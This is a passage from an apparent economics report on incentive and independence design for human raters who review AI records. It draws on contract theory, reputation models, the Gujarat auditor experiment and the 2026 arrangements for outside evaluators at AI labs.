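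Hoffmann and colleagues cite evidence that companies with more growth opportunities and more research spending pay their executives over longer periods. This pattern fits the theory if evidence about those executives' decisions arrives late. But executives can usually afford to wait longer for their pay than someone on a monthly contract, so the pattern does not show that similar delays would suit raters.

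### When a bonus depends on a manager's opinion

Planted faults measure only part of what a good rater does. A manager may also want to reward raters who explain verdicts clearly or notice problems in the instructions. A court can't easily verify such contributions, so a bonus for them depends on an informal promise.

Halac (2012) explains that the value of a continuing relationship limits the payments each side can credibly promise. Suppose a company has promised $5,000 to each of its 40 raters. Refusing to pay would save $200,000, so the promise is credible only if losing the raters' trust would cost the company more than that. This may be true with two years of work ahead but is unlikely in the project's final month.

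The problem is worse when only the manager knows how good the work was. *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (Fuchs 2007) shows that a contract must destroy some value after bad evaluations, because a company that keeps every bonus it withholds has a reason to call good work bad. Money the rater loses must therefore go to someone other than the company. The 2005 version of the paper gives the example of baseball clubs that fine players and donate the money to charity.

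Fuchs proves that without such an arrangement, a contract of fixed length cannot motivate any effort. In the last period, the manager would always report that the work was bad to save money, so the worker makes no effort. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the period before, so the same reasoning applies there and in every earlier period.

If the money does go elsewhere, the best contract in Fuchs's model gives the worker no feedback until the end and imposes a penalty only if every evaluation was bad. A rater who learned in March that February's evaluation was good could no longer receive the penalty and would have no reason to work for the rest of the year. Without that feedback, the rater must keep working in case all the earlier evaluations were bad.

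Let *c* be the cost of effort, *p* the chance of a good evaluation after careful work and *q* the chance after careless work. The average loss caused by the penalty is

*c*(1 − *p*)/(*p* − *q*)

The average loss per evaluation does not depend on the length of the contract, so it is cheaper to combine many periods into one evaluation. Suppose the company plants two faults a month, only the manager sees whether the rater catches them, and the manager calls a month bad when the rater misses both. A careful rater has a bad month 9% of the time, and a rater who skims has one 81% of the time. The average loss is then $750 per evaluation, which comes to $9,000 a year with monthly evaluations and $750 with a single annual one.

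But the penalty grows quickly, from $8,333 for one month to $92,600 for two months together and over $1 million for three. Under limited liability, only the one-month penalty is possible. For jobs with no fixed end, Fuchs considers dismissal as the penalty, with reviews at regular intervals. The more valuable the job is to the worker, the longer the employer can wait between reviews.

Fuchs contrasts these contracts with those in Levin (2003), where the manager truthfully reveals each evaluation as it happens. Fuchs's longer intervals cost less when both sides are patient. Employers could also use a tournament, where money one worker loses goes to another. The company then gains nothing by giving low ratings, although raters competing for the same money may be less willing to help each other.

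### Learning without giving away the result

The worker in Fuchs's model already knows how to do the job, but raters need to find out what they missed. *Vague by Design* (2021) models a worker whose ability affects how much effort achieves. Evaluations in that model involve a trade-off because they determine both the cost of incentives and how much the worker learns.

The advice from other models is also mixed. Lizzeri, Meyer and Persico (1999), in *The Incentive Effects of Interim Performance Evaluations*, find that feedback often makes people work harder if the pay plan stays the same. But an employer who can redesign the plan can motivate people more cheaply without feedback. In *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo recommend giving no feedback at first and then full transparency, for jobs where the employer can judge performance only as a success or failure.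 Keeping people uninformed can make them work longer, but it also makes them more expensive to motivate.

A rater on a three-month contract who needs three catches to be renewed could reach that number in the second month. If the company told the rater immediately, the rater could skim for the rest of the contract without risking renewal. This is another reason to hold back scored results until each renewal and give prompt feedback only on practice records. Holding back results protects the incentive for at most three months at a time, but doing so for longer would leave raters repeating mistakes they could have corrected.

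### Tests that work whenever the contract stops

Many projects have no planned end, and a company that checks a rater's results every month has many chances to dismiss a careful person by mistake. If it reviewed raters every three months and dismissed those who caught at most one of six planted faults, each review would wrongly dismiss 1.1% of careful raters. After three years, about 12% would have lost their jobs.

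*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, October 2026) studies a similar problem, in which companies that sell access to AI models may secretly use a cheaper model than the customer paid for. The paper does not study raters, but raters' contracts can also stop without warning.

They show that two common forms of pay can fail if the customer is free to leave. The first is a large payment made only if every task succeeds. If the customer leaves after the first failure, the provider always ends with nothing and has no reason to use the better model. The second is a payment for each success, which fails if the customer leaves after the first success and the better model raises cost by a larger proportion than it raises the success rate. In their data, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61% of coding tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50%, but Opus cost more than three times as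 much.

Their solution keeps a running score of how much better careless work explains the results than careful work does. The company in the example could start each rater at 1 and update the score after every planted fault:

- A miss multiplies the score by 3, because skimmers miss 90% of planted faults and careful raters miss 30%.
- A catch divides it by 7, because skimmers catch 10% and careful raters catch 70%.

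If the company withholds the bonus only when the score is above 20, a careful rater has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding that score, however long the job lasts. With these numbers, the chance is about 3.4%. A skimmer has a 73% chance of exceeding it within three planted faults and a 91% chance within six, which takes three months.

To choose these multipliers, the company needs to know how often skimmers catch planted faults. If it knows only how often careful workers catch them, it can use a method described by Velasevic and colleagues that still protects careful workers. For example, it could multiply the score by 1.7 after a miss and by 0.7 after a catch. A new rater would then need six misses in a row to cross the line, instead of three.

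The bonus still has to be large enough. According to Velasevic and colleagues, the lowest possible cap on payment depends on the extra cost of good work divided by how well the results distinguish it from bad work. The calculation resembles dividing $6,000 by 0.28, except that the company has to allow for the worst possible time to stop. Their cheapest contract sets a limit of 1, which would deny the bonus to a careful rater who missed the only planted fault so far. A higher limit protects careful raters better but requires a larger payment.

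Their main model also assumes that the provider chooses between good and bad service at the start. A rater, however, can work carefully for a year and then begin to skim. After 17 catches and 7 misses, the rater's score would be so low that they could skim for about eighteen months before it reached 20. The company should therefore restart the score at each renewal or give less weight to old results, although each restart exposes careful raters to a new 5% risk.

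### Whether raters can believe the promises

Akerlof and Katz assume that employers are honest and dismiss only workers they catch shirking. Real employers can save money by finding a reason to dismiss someone just before a bonus is due. Fuchs notes that Shapiro and Stiglitz had the same worry about deposits, which an employer could keep by falsely accusing the worker of shirking.

An employer that catches a worker early could gain by staying silent because, as Akerlof and Katz point out, the unsuspecting worker would keep building up delayed pay that the firm could cancel at the end. They add that this could lead to unfair-dismissal claims in some US states and would break the rules in many European countries. Other raters would also learn to distrust delayed pay.

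Raters already have reasons to be sceptical, because projects can end abruptly, as Katya's and the television worker's did. Neither case proves that the employer acted in bad faith, since an AI developer may have withdrawn the work. But losing a completion bonus hurts a rater just as much when the developer made the decision.

Delayed pay costs more when raters doubt they will receive it. If they think the company has a 50% chance of honouring a $4,500 completion bonus, the bonus motivates them about as much as a certain payment of $2,250. Doubling the bonus would restore its expected value but also give the company twice as much to gain by breaking its promise, which could make raters trust the company even less.

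The company can make its promises more believable by giving the money to an independent trustee at the start. The contract should state the pass mark, the payment date and what happens if the project ends early. Someone outside the project should settle disputes, and any forfeited money should go to charity or to other raters, so the company does not profit from a low score.

A new intermediary with uncertain clients may not be able to offer these protections. It should instead pay raters promptly and spend more on checks. If better checks meant that skimming raised a rater's monthly chance of dismissal by 56 percentage points rather than 28, the job would need to be worth only $10,700 more than the rater's next best option, half as much as before.

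## Building a reputation and a career for raters

A completion bonus motivates raters only if they trust the company to pay it, and only until the project ends. A reputation can last longer. If other employers pay more for raters with good records, raters have a reason to read carefully even in the last month of a contract. Economists call this motive career concerns. It is strongest among newcomers, and it can push raters to favour verdicts that make them look competent over correct ones.

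### Why effort fades once employers know a worker

The standard model comes from Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*. A worker's output in each period is

*y* = *η* + *a* + *ε*

where *η* is ability, *a* is effort and *ε* is luck. Nobody knows *η* at the start, including the worker. Employers see output but not effort. They compete for workers, so the wage equals the output they expect, and they pay it in advance. Effort can therefore pay off only through later wages, which happens in four steps:

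1. Employers subtract the effort they expect from the output they see, and treat the remainder as a noisy measure of ability.
2. They average this measure with their existing belief. If *h* is the precision of that belief (one divided by its variance) and *h*ₑ is the precision of one period's evidence, the new result has a weight of *h*ₑ/(*h* + *h*ₑ).
3. A worker who tries harder produces more, looks more able and earns more in every later period.
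4. Each result makes the belief more precise, so the next one changes it less and the reward for effort falls.

Suppose employers' first impression is as informative as one year of results, and the worker values next year's pay 10% less than this year's. Effort is efficient when one more unit of output is worth one unit to the worker.

| Year | Weight of this year's result in next year's wage | Total career reward for one more unit of output |
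|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.56 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.53 |

New workers try too hard, and experienced workers don't try hard enough. Employers expect the extra effort from newcomers, so it doesn't fool them, but a newcomer who tried less hard would look less able than they are. Holmstrom cites a study by Medoff and Abraham in which younger people were more productive than older people in the same kind of job, though he does not consider the evidence very strong.

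The reward need not fall to zero if ability keeps changing, because old results become less relevant. If the yearly change in ability has a tenth of the variance of luck, employers eventually give the latest year a weight of 27%, and the reward settles at 0.71. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some of the mathematics but doesn't change the results qualitatively.

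A company can therefore rely more on career concerns to motivate new raters and should reserve bonuses for veterans. It could also test veterans on new kinds of record. Someone who was good at reviewing software logs may be poor at judging a financial model, so employers would learn something new from the result.

### Updating a score after each planted fault

A company can base a rater's reputation on whether the rater catches planted faults. With the catch rates assumed earlier, each catch multiplies the odds that a rater is careful by 7, and each miss divides them by 3. Starting from even odds, one catch raises the probability that the rater is careful to 87.5%, and one miss lowers it to 25%. After two catches it is 98%, and after one catch and one miss it is 70%.

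The calculation should allow for raters changing their habits. Otherwise, a rater with a good first year could skim for more than a year before the estimated probability that they are careful fell back to 50%. Suppose 5% of careful raters start skimming each month and 5% of skimmers become careful. Then even a rater with a perfect record has at most a 95% chance of being careful at the start of a month. Two misses that month reduce the probability to 68%, and two more the next month reduce it to 18%. A careful rater has less than a 1% chance of missing all four.

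Companies may prefer to show raters a weighted average of their results, which is easier to explain. The table compares three half-lives (the time a result takes to lose half its weight). It assumes a long history and two planted faults a month. The last column also assumes that pay follows the score exactly and that raters value money 2% less for each month they wait for it.

| Half-life | Typical error in a careful rater's score | Fall after three months of skimming | Share of the reward for extra care left after the wait |
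|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11 points | 30 points | 91% |
| 6 months | 8 points | 18 points | 84% |
| 12 months | 6 points | 10 points | 73% |

A short half-life rewards raters sooner and detects a decline faster, but it makes the score noisier. About six months is a reasonable choice and roughly matches the assumption that 5% of raters change each month. For a promotion that is hard to reverse, the company should look at a longer period.

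The events a company publicises can also affect how hard its raters work. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm's past investment determines its quality. If customers learn only from impressive successes, firms work while their reputation is low and ease off once it is high. If customers learn only from failures, firms with good reputations keep working to protect them, while those with poor ones may give up. A company that publicised only great catches would therefore risk its most respected raters easing off, while publicising only misses would give a rater with a bad record little reason to improve. Counting both, and giving misses less weight as they age, reduces these risks.

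### Ranks, promotions and records that raters can keep

A certificate can replace a cash bonus if it raises a rater's later pay. In the running example, a company that tracks time needs to pay a rater a bonus of about $14,200 for catching at least 15 of 24 planted faults. A certificate with the same pass mark would be worth $14,400 if it added $5 an hour to a full-time rater's pay for eighteen months. Another employer might pay part of that $14,400.

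Promotion to senior rater is a weaker incentive when there are few posts. If the four best scorers out of 40 careful raters are promoted, each has a 10% chance. The post must then be worth $120,000 to offset the $12,000 a year that a rater can still gain by skimming under time tracking. At an extra $20 an hour, a senior rater would need more than three years to earn that much. If the raters are equally careful, their ranking would also depend mostly on luck. Employers should instead let everyone who passes the mark apply, then choose among them by testing the work that senior raters do, such as settling appeals and explaining missed faults.

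Promotions differ from cash because giving one to the wrong person reduces the value of the work. Madsen, Williams and Skrzypacz (2025), in *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments*, study how an employer should combine bonuses with prizes such as promotions and perks. The best scheme in their model withholds prizes after failure and gives extra ones after success, sometimes with a cash bonus. As the employer asks for more effort, the prizes become a stronger incentive, while the cash bonus may rise or fall. Madsen et al. suggest this helps explain why career incentives are so common and performance pay is relatively rare.

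Smaller rewards could include paid study time or a choice of projects. *3 Years, 2 Papers, 1 Course Off* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2020) analyses rewards of this kind, such as a lighter teaching load for productive academics. A common rule gives the reward for a fixed term to anyone whose recent output reaches a target, but it works well only if the employer looks at a long enough history. Employers can instead keep a running score that rises with output and falls with each reward. Some version of this rule is always optimal in the paper's model.

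Gupta and colleagues show why with a worker whose effort has a 50% chance of producing nothing in any period. If the reward depends on three periods of output, the worker will miss it at least one-eighth of the time, no matter how hard they try. Suppose our company gave a paid study day to raters who caught at least four of the six faults planted each quarter. A careful rater would earn about three days a year. If every four catches earned a day and catches carried over between quarters, the same rater would earn slightly more than four. A skimmer, who would earn almost none under the quarterly rule, would also earn one about every twenty months. The paper's results are theoretical and do not show how much raters would value a study day.

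A reputation can help a rater find other work only if employers can see and trust it. A portable record could give the dates, the number of planted faults, the number caught, how often other raters caught the same faults, and whether an assistant was available. It should cover the whole period, or raters would show only their best months. The company can provide this record without revealing confidential logs or reusable checks. Because a bad result could follow a rater to the next job, appeals must be complete before the record is final.

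The company has reason to refuse to issue raters' records, because it pays for the checks and a rival can use the results to hire away its best raters. Clients could solve this by requiring their contractors to issue records in the same format, so that each firm receives information as well as sharing it.

There is little public evidence of career paths for raters in 2025 and 2026. Press accounts mostly describe hourly contracts and projects that could stop within days or weeks. Other workers reviewed Katya's samples, so some projects had a reviewing role, but the coverage doesn't describe how workers got that role or mention any measured record she could take elsewhere. METR's staff help flag suspicious runs, so an evaluator's own employees do some of the review. Most contractors would probably find a record they could download at the end of each contract more convincing than a promise of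 future promotion.

### Following the majority to look able

Concern for their reputation can make people hide what they know. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) explains how managers who worry about their standing in the labour market may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information.

In a simple version of the model, half of the managers are smart and get the right signal about an investment 90% of the time, while the rest get it 50% of the time. No manager knows which kind they are, and the investment has a 60% chance of being good. Suppose one manager invests after a good signal, and a colleague then gets a bad signal. The two signals cancel out, so the colleague still thinks the investment is 60% likely to be good.

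If the market assumes the colleague's decision is honest, someone who turns out to be right has a 64% chance of being smart, and someone who is wrong has a 17% chance. Investing gives the colleague an expected reputation of 45%, compared with 36% for reporting the bad signal honestly. The colleague therefore copies, and the market learns nothing from the decision.

Scharfstein and Stein thought herding required smart managers to make similar mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that it generally happens even when managers' signals are independent. In their symmetric case, even the first manager to decide, who has nobody to copy, won't honestly report a bad signal if the chance that an investment is good exceeds the average reliability of the signals. A rater faces a similar problem because 96% of records have no serious fault. Suppose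 a warning sign appears in 70% of faulty records and 30% of sound ones. A record with that sign still has only about a 9% chance of containing a serious fault, so a rater who sees it will usually look more accurate by approving the record.

A score based on agreement with the majority makes this worse. Suppose four careful raters independently review the same record, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on a sound one, and only one reports a fault. The chance that this particular rater is right is

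0.04 × 0.7 × 0.3³ / (0.04 × 0.7 × 0.3³ + 0.96 × 0.01 × 0.99³) ≈ 7.5%

If we didn't know the other verdicts, the same report would have a 74% chance of being right. If two of the four raters reported a fault, the chance would be 95%. So the majority is usually right about a lone report, but basing reputation on agreement with the majority would lower a rater's standing even when that rater was the only one to catch a real fault. If each careful rater has only a 30% chance of noticing a subtle fault, exactly one of the four will catch it 41% of the time, and at least three will catch it only 8% of the time.

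A report from only one rater is still worth checking. If a senior rater paid $100 an hour needs half an hour to check the step named in the report, the company spends about $670 for each real fault it confirms this way, compared with $6,400 through ordinary careful review. The company should collect every verdict before showing raters what others decided, and base their reputations on the result of the check. It should also expect a careful rater with a 1% false-alarm rate to make four or five false reports a year.

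Raters who care about their reputation may misreport even without a majority to follow. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies a single expert whose reputation depends on both the report and what later happens. The expert usually does not want to report honestly and can credibly communicate only part of the evidence. *Professional advice* (2006) finds that, in a related model, the expert can credibly convey no more than two different messages. A rater may then report only a yes or a no, even on a form that asks for a probability. A proper scoring rule avoids this if pay depends directly on the published formula and not on a manager's judgment of the rater's ability.

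People seem to be more honest than these models predict. In a laboratory test, *Looking into Crystal Balls* found that many participants reported truthfully even when honesty did not serve their interests. Evaluators also gave too much credit to people who happened to be right, which reduced the incentive to misreport. The participants had no careers at stake, so the result is only partly reassuring. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite research from outside the laboratory that found correlated errors among security analysts. The correlation fits herding but could have other causes.

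Forecasting tournaments can have the opposite problem of rewarding exaggerated forecasts. Suppose 40 raters all believe that a program has a 30% chance of failing, and only the most accurate forecast wins a prize. If everyone is honest, they tie, and each has a 1 in 40 chance of winning. A rater who states 100% while the others stay honest has a 30% chance, because they win if the program fails. Scoring raters on more questions would reduce the advantage of exaggerating, but raters of long records may see few outcomes in a year. Paying each rater for their own score is safer than giving a prize or promotion to the top forecaster.

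### Avoiding verdicts that look suspicious

Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, show that concern for reputation can destroy the whole value of a relationship. In their example, half of the cars brought to a mechanic need a tune-up and half need a new engine, but the customers can't tell which. An honest mechanic wants to make the right repair, but there is a small chance that the mechanic is a bad one who always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic made but not whether the cars needed them.

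Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer, the wrong one costs 2, and customers start out thinking there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad. Each engine replacement doubles those odds. After eight in a row, the chance is about 72%, and customers stay away because they would lose on average. An honest mechanic who has replaced seven engines in a row, and whose next car also needs a new engine, has a reason to do a tune-up instead, because the wrong repair would prove that they are honest.

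Customers can work this out, so they stop coming after seven engines. The honest mechanic then avoids the seventh engine too, because it would drive customers away, and the same reasoning continues backwards until nobody comes at all. According to Wolitzky's notes, if customers always return to a mechanic they know to be honest, the market collapses in this way whenever the mechanic is patient enough. With these payoffs, that means valuing the next customer at least 75% as much as the current one.

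Raters can face this pressure in either direction. If managers suspect people of inventing faults to collect bounties, a rater who has already reported three this week may keep quiet about a fourth. If managers worry more about skimming, approvals look suspicious. Without an assistant, even careful raters have months with no catches, but skimmers have far more. A manager who starts out thinking a rater is as likely to be careful as to be skimming should lower the probability that the rater is careful to 27% after such a month. A rater with no catches near the end of the month may therefore report a doubtful fault to show that they have been reading.

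*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) shows that the problem arises only when customers are free to leave and every action that would make them stay risks looking bad. Showing customers whether the repair worked doesn't solve the problem if this information is sometimes wrong. Knowing that some mechanics are always honest doesn't help much either, unless they are much more common than bad ones. *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting* (Deb, Mitchell and Pai, 2022) similarly finds that reputation can make incentives too strong when an expert wants above all to be kept on.

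Ely and Välimäki find that the loss is avoidable when everyone involved has long-term aims. A rater who moves among short projects, with a new manager each time, is in a worse position than one whose employer will see the results of many more checks. The employer can commit to giving raters work regardless of how many faults they report, and judge them only on records whose answers it knows. Those records should include clean ones, where an invented fault counts against the rater. It should also keep project managers from dropping a rater because of a run of verdicts. (Whether the developer should have any say in dismissing raters is a separate question.)

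### Scores that rise until they say little

Managers' ratings can also lose their meaning. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that average ratings of sellers rose substantially in five online marketplaces. One of its datasets covers more than 5 million transactions over more than ten years in an online labour market, according to slides by Filippas and colleagues.

Some of the increase reflected more satisfied customers. But an earlier version of the paper, Filippas and Horton's *Reputation in the Long-Run*, attributes at least 35% to 45% of it to lower standards. In its model, people are worse off when they give bad feedback, and what counts as bad depends on how future employers read the score. If most workers have five stars, four stars can keep someone from getting a job, so a considerate employer gives five. As more employers do this, four stars look even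 worse. A new feedback system on the marketplace provided a test. Employers were candid while their answers were private, but scores began to rise once the answers became public.

Suppose managers give their top mark to 70% of careful raters and 10% of skimmers. If a rater is equally likely to be either, a top mark raises the probability that the rater is careful from 50% to 87.5%, as catching a planted fault does. If managers later give the top mark to 99% of careful raters and 90% of skimmers, it raises that probability from 50% to only 52%. Most of the information is then in the rare lower mark, which reduces the probability from 50% to 9%.

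An inflated score can still be useful after enough ratings. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, estimate from eBay data and a survey that buyers can identify a seller's type with more than 95% probability after 25 transactions, even though the ratings are biased. In our example, 25 top marks in a row would raise the probability that a rater is careful to 92%. But an eBay seller may complete 25 sales in a week, while a manager who gives one considered mark a month would take about two years to give 25.

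Portable records should therefore use raters' scores on planted faults instead of managers' praise. Managers can give their opinions privately to whoever assigns training, where a low mark does the rater less harm. Scores on planted faults can rise too if the people who build the faults make them easier. The company can detect this by giving new raters some unused older faults alongside current ones. If the raters catch 70% of the old faults and 85% of the new ones, the new faults are easier, and the company should adjust the scores before comparing raters from different years.

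### When AI can do the work that builds a reputation

A good record is less informative if a rater could have produced it with AI. Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, models research assistants who work for a professor in the hope of a recommendation for a doctoral programme. AI lets an assistant with little ability or effort produce polished routine work, which Wang calls effort laundering. As AI improves, strong and weak assistants become equally likely to produce good routine work. A professor who wants to stay credible must then ignore routine work and base recommendations on original work that AI can't do alone.

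The same thing can happen to planted faults. If a private model catches half of them, and both careful raters and skimmers use it, careful raters catch 85% and skimmers 55%. For a rater who starts with a 50% probability of being careful, one catch raises that probability to only 61%, compared with 87.5% without the private model. A miss still lowers it to 25%.

When the number of posts is fixed, making a qualification easier to earn also makes it worth less. Wang describes an arms race in which AI makes everyone more productive, more assistants earn strong recommendations, and each recommendation gives a smaller chance of admission. If 20 of 40 raters earn a certificate and compete for four senior posts, each has a 20% chance on average. If AI helps all 40 pass, the chance falls to 10%, and raters may have to earn more certificates just to keep up.

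Wang's paper contains no data, and its solution depends on original work remaining hard for AI. That may not stay true for long, and reaching a verdict on a long record is partly routine work anyway. Wang's practical suggestions depend less on this. They include short oral examinations, records of how people did the work, standard disclosure of AI use, and occasional random attempts to reproduce a result.

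Once a quarter, the company could ask each rater to spend half an hour explaining a recent verdict to a senior rater, with the log open but no AI assistant. The rater would have to show where they looked, what they ruled out and why a suspicious step was harmless. At $60 an hour for the rater and $100 for the senior rater, this would cost $80 a session, or $12,800 a year for all 40 raters. A rater could still prepare by studying an AI-written explanation, so the senior rater should choose the verdict without notice and ask about parts of the log it did not mention.

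## Keeping raters independent of the developer they judge

The pay plans so far assume that the employer wants to know about every serious fault, but a company that sells the AI system under review may not. A reported fault can delay a launch or upset a client, while an approval does the company no harm until something goes wrong. Raters may then have good reasons to read carefully but stronger reasons not to report the faults they find.

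### How strict raters disappear

Suppose the invented company tracks time and pays $833 for each planted fault caught. A rater values the job at $15,000 more than their next best option, and believes that each real fault they report raises their chance of losing it by 10 percentage points. Reporting a real fault therefore costs the rater $1,500. The company plants faults in 5% of records, so about 57% of the faults that a rater finds are planted. On average, reporting a fault earns the rater $473 and costs them $648, so the bonus no longer gives them a reason to look. A rater who can recognise the planted faults does better by reporting only those.

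An employer can also end up with mostly lenient raters through its contract renewals, without frightening anyone into changing a verdict. Suppose half of the raters are strict and half are lenient. Every three months the company declines to renew 30% of the strict raters and 5% of the lenient ones, and it fills the gaps from a pool that is half strict and half lenient. After four rounds of renewals, only 31% of its raters are strict, and the share eventually settles at one in seven.

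Contractors can pass the same pressure down to their raters. A developer might try two contractors with 40 raters each. The first firm's raters read carefully and report 45 serious faults a month, while the second firm's raters skim and report 6. If the developer cares most about its launch date, it may give the second firm the next project. The first firm then has a reason to shorten its raters' reviews, or to question every fault they report but none of their approvals. To the raters, this pressure may look like an ordinary deadline.

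### The experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat faced similar pressure. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a way to remove it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, a court order had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and allowed the regulator to disqualify auditors who filed false reports, but plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants paid about $480 per audit on average, while proper sampling and testing cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the samples.

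The study covered 473 plants over two years. A random 233 of them moved to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 an audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

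Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants that still chose their own auditors.

| Measure | Plant chose the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over repeat readings, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
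| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

(Just below the limit means between 75% and 100% of it.)

The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, though some auditors clearly still invented readings. Better auditors do not explain the change, because firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pollutant as within the limit under the new one. A direct comparison of these firms' readings with the repeat readings pointed the same way but was too imprecise to rule out chance.

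Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was small and uncertain. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the average difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

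Plants had good reason to respond to honest audits because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the study. The regulator also reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, which may explain why those plants improved most.

The experiment can't show how much each part contributed because random assignment, central payment and repeat readings started together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who expects repeat readings still gains from a reputation for leniency if assignment isn't random, and a plant can pay a randomly assigned auditor on the side if no one repeats the readings.

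The accuracy bonus started in the second year, which provides some separate evidence on its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This comparison was not randomised, so something else could have changed at the same time. Weaker evidence suggests that auditors working under the old system became more accurate after a surprise repeat reading at one of their plants.

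Repeat readings worked in Gujarat partly because more than 40% of readings exceeded the limit, so a small sample exposed many false reports. Serious faults are too rare in the invented company's records for repeat reviews to work as well, so an independent body should use planted faults instead. It should create these faults itself, because a developer that controls the checks could make them too easy.

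### When borrowers pay for their own credit ratings

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debt, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of how this affects ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one agency that judged collateralised debt obligations (investments backed by a pool of debts). The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side. The gap between their judgements also predicted later downgrades.

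Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Neither study randomly assigned who paid, so the agencies or teams may have differed in other ways. But a larger difference when more business is at stake is what one would expect if agencies were protecting future business.

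In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement that required bond issuers to pay credit rating agencies upfront. An issuer that has already paid can't withhold the fee after a bad rating, but it can still take its next bond to another agency. Paying a rating contractor in advance has the same weakness if the developer alone decides who gets the next project.

### Who should hire, assign, pay and dismiss

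The strongest arrangement gives all four powers to a body that does not gain from approvals. Developers would pay into a fund at the start of the year, and the body would use it to hire raters, assign them and pay them the same whatever they found. If administration added 5% to the wage bill in the running example, it would cost about $230,000 a year. The body would also need several developers as clients or other sources of money, because if it depended on a single developer, it would face the same pressure as the raters.

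Random assignment can send a rater to a system they don't know well. Suppose raters who know the system find 70% of serious faults and raters new to it find 60%. Random assignment is still better if the raters who know the system would keep quiet about more than one in seven of the faults they find. The body can reduce the loss by choosing at random among raters with the right expertise, but a narrow field may have only two or three such raters.

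A developer should be able to ask for a rater's removal because of a leak, a conflict of interest or poor results on planted faults, but a separate body should decide. This protects strict raters, but it also protects bad ones. If a rater who skims stays for another three months while the body considers the case, the developer misses about three serious faults that a careful rater would have caught.

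A developer that keeps its raters on staff can at least have them report to a board committee instead of to the manager responsible for the launch. This costs little and lets the raters keep their access, but the company still controls their pay and careers.

### Fixed terms, dissent, confidentiality and later jobs

Raters who serve a fixed term with one developer don't have to please it to be renewed. The independent body can still reward careful work with another term at a different developer. If each rater works at half speed for the first month after a move, rotating all 40 once a year costs $144,000 in wasted wages, about 3% of the wage bill. Rotation does little to keep raters independent if the developer can choose the next one, as Gujarat's three-year limit showed.

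Raters also need a way to report a fault that their manager wants to drop. These reports should go to someone outside the project who can keep the rater's original verdict on file, even if most colleagues disagree. Checking the false alarms from 40 careful raters would cost about $9,200 a year in a senior rater's time.

The channel must also protect the developer's own staff, because outside raters rely on them for information. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would make an evaluator's work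 harder, whoever is right about the dismissals.

A confidentiality agreement should list exactly what raters must keep secret and let them state publicly when a developer has withheld or removed something. But a developer may show less to raters who can speak publicly. If the company withheld the files needed to find one in ten of the faults that careful raters now catch, they would miss about 54 more serious faults a year.

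Hoping for a job with the developer can influence a rater as much as fearing the loss of the current one. A six-month ban on taking such a job would reduce this influence, but a rater offered $20 an hour more would lose $19,200 by waiting. Some good specialists would refuse these terms unless the body paid them more. A shorter ban with a duty to disclose job talks would cost less but rely more on the rater's honesty.

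### The outside evaluators of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. These evaluators judge whole models and safety practices, so their work is broader than reviewing records, but the same questions about independence apply.

Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Its employees can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Other evaluators have less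 freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report, needs permission to publish.

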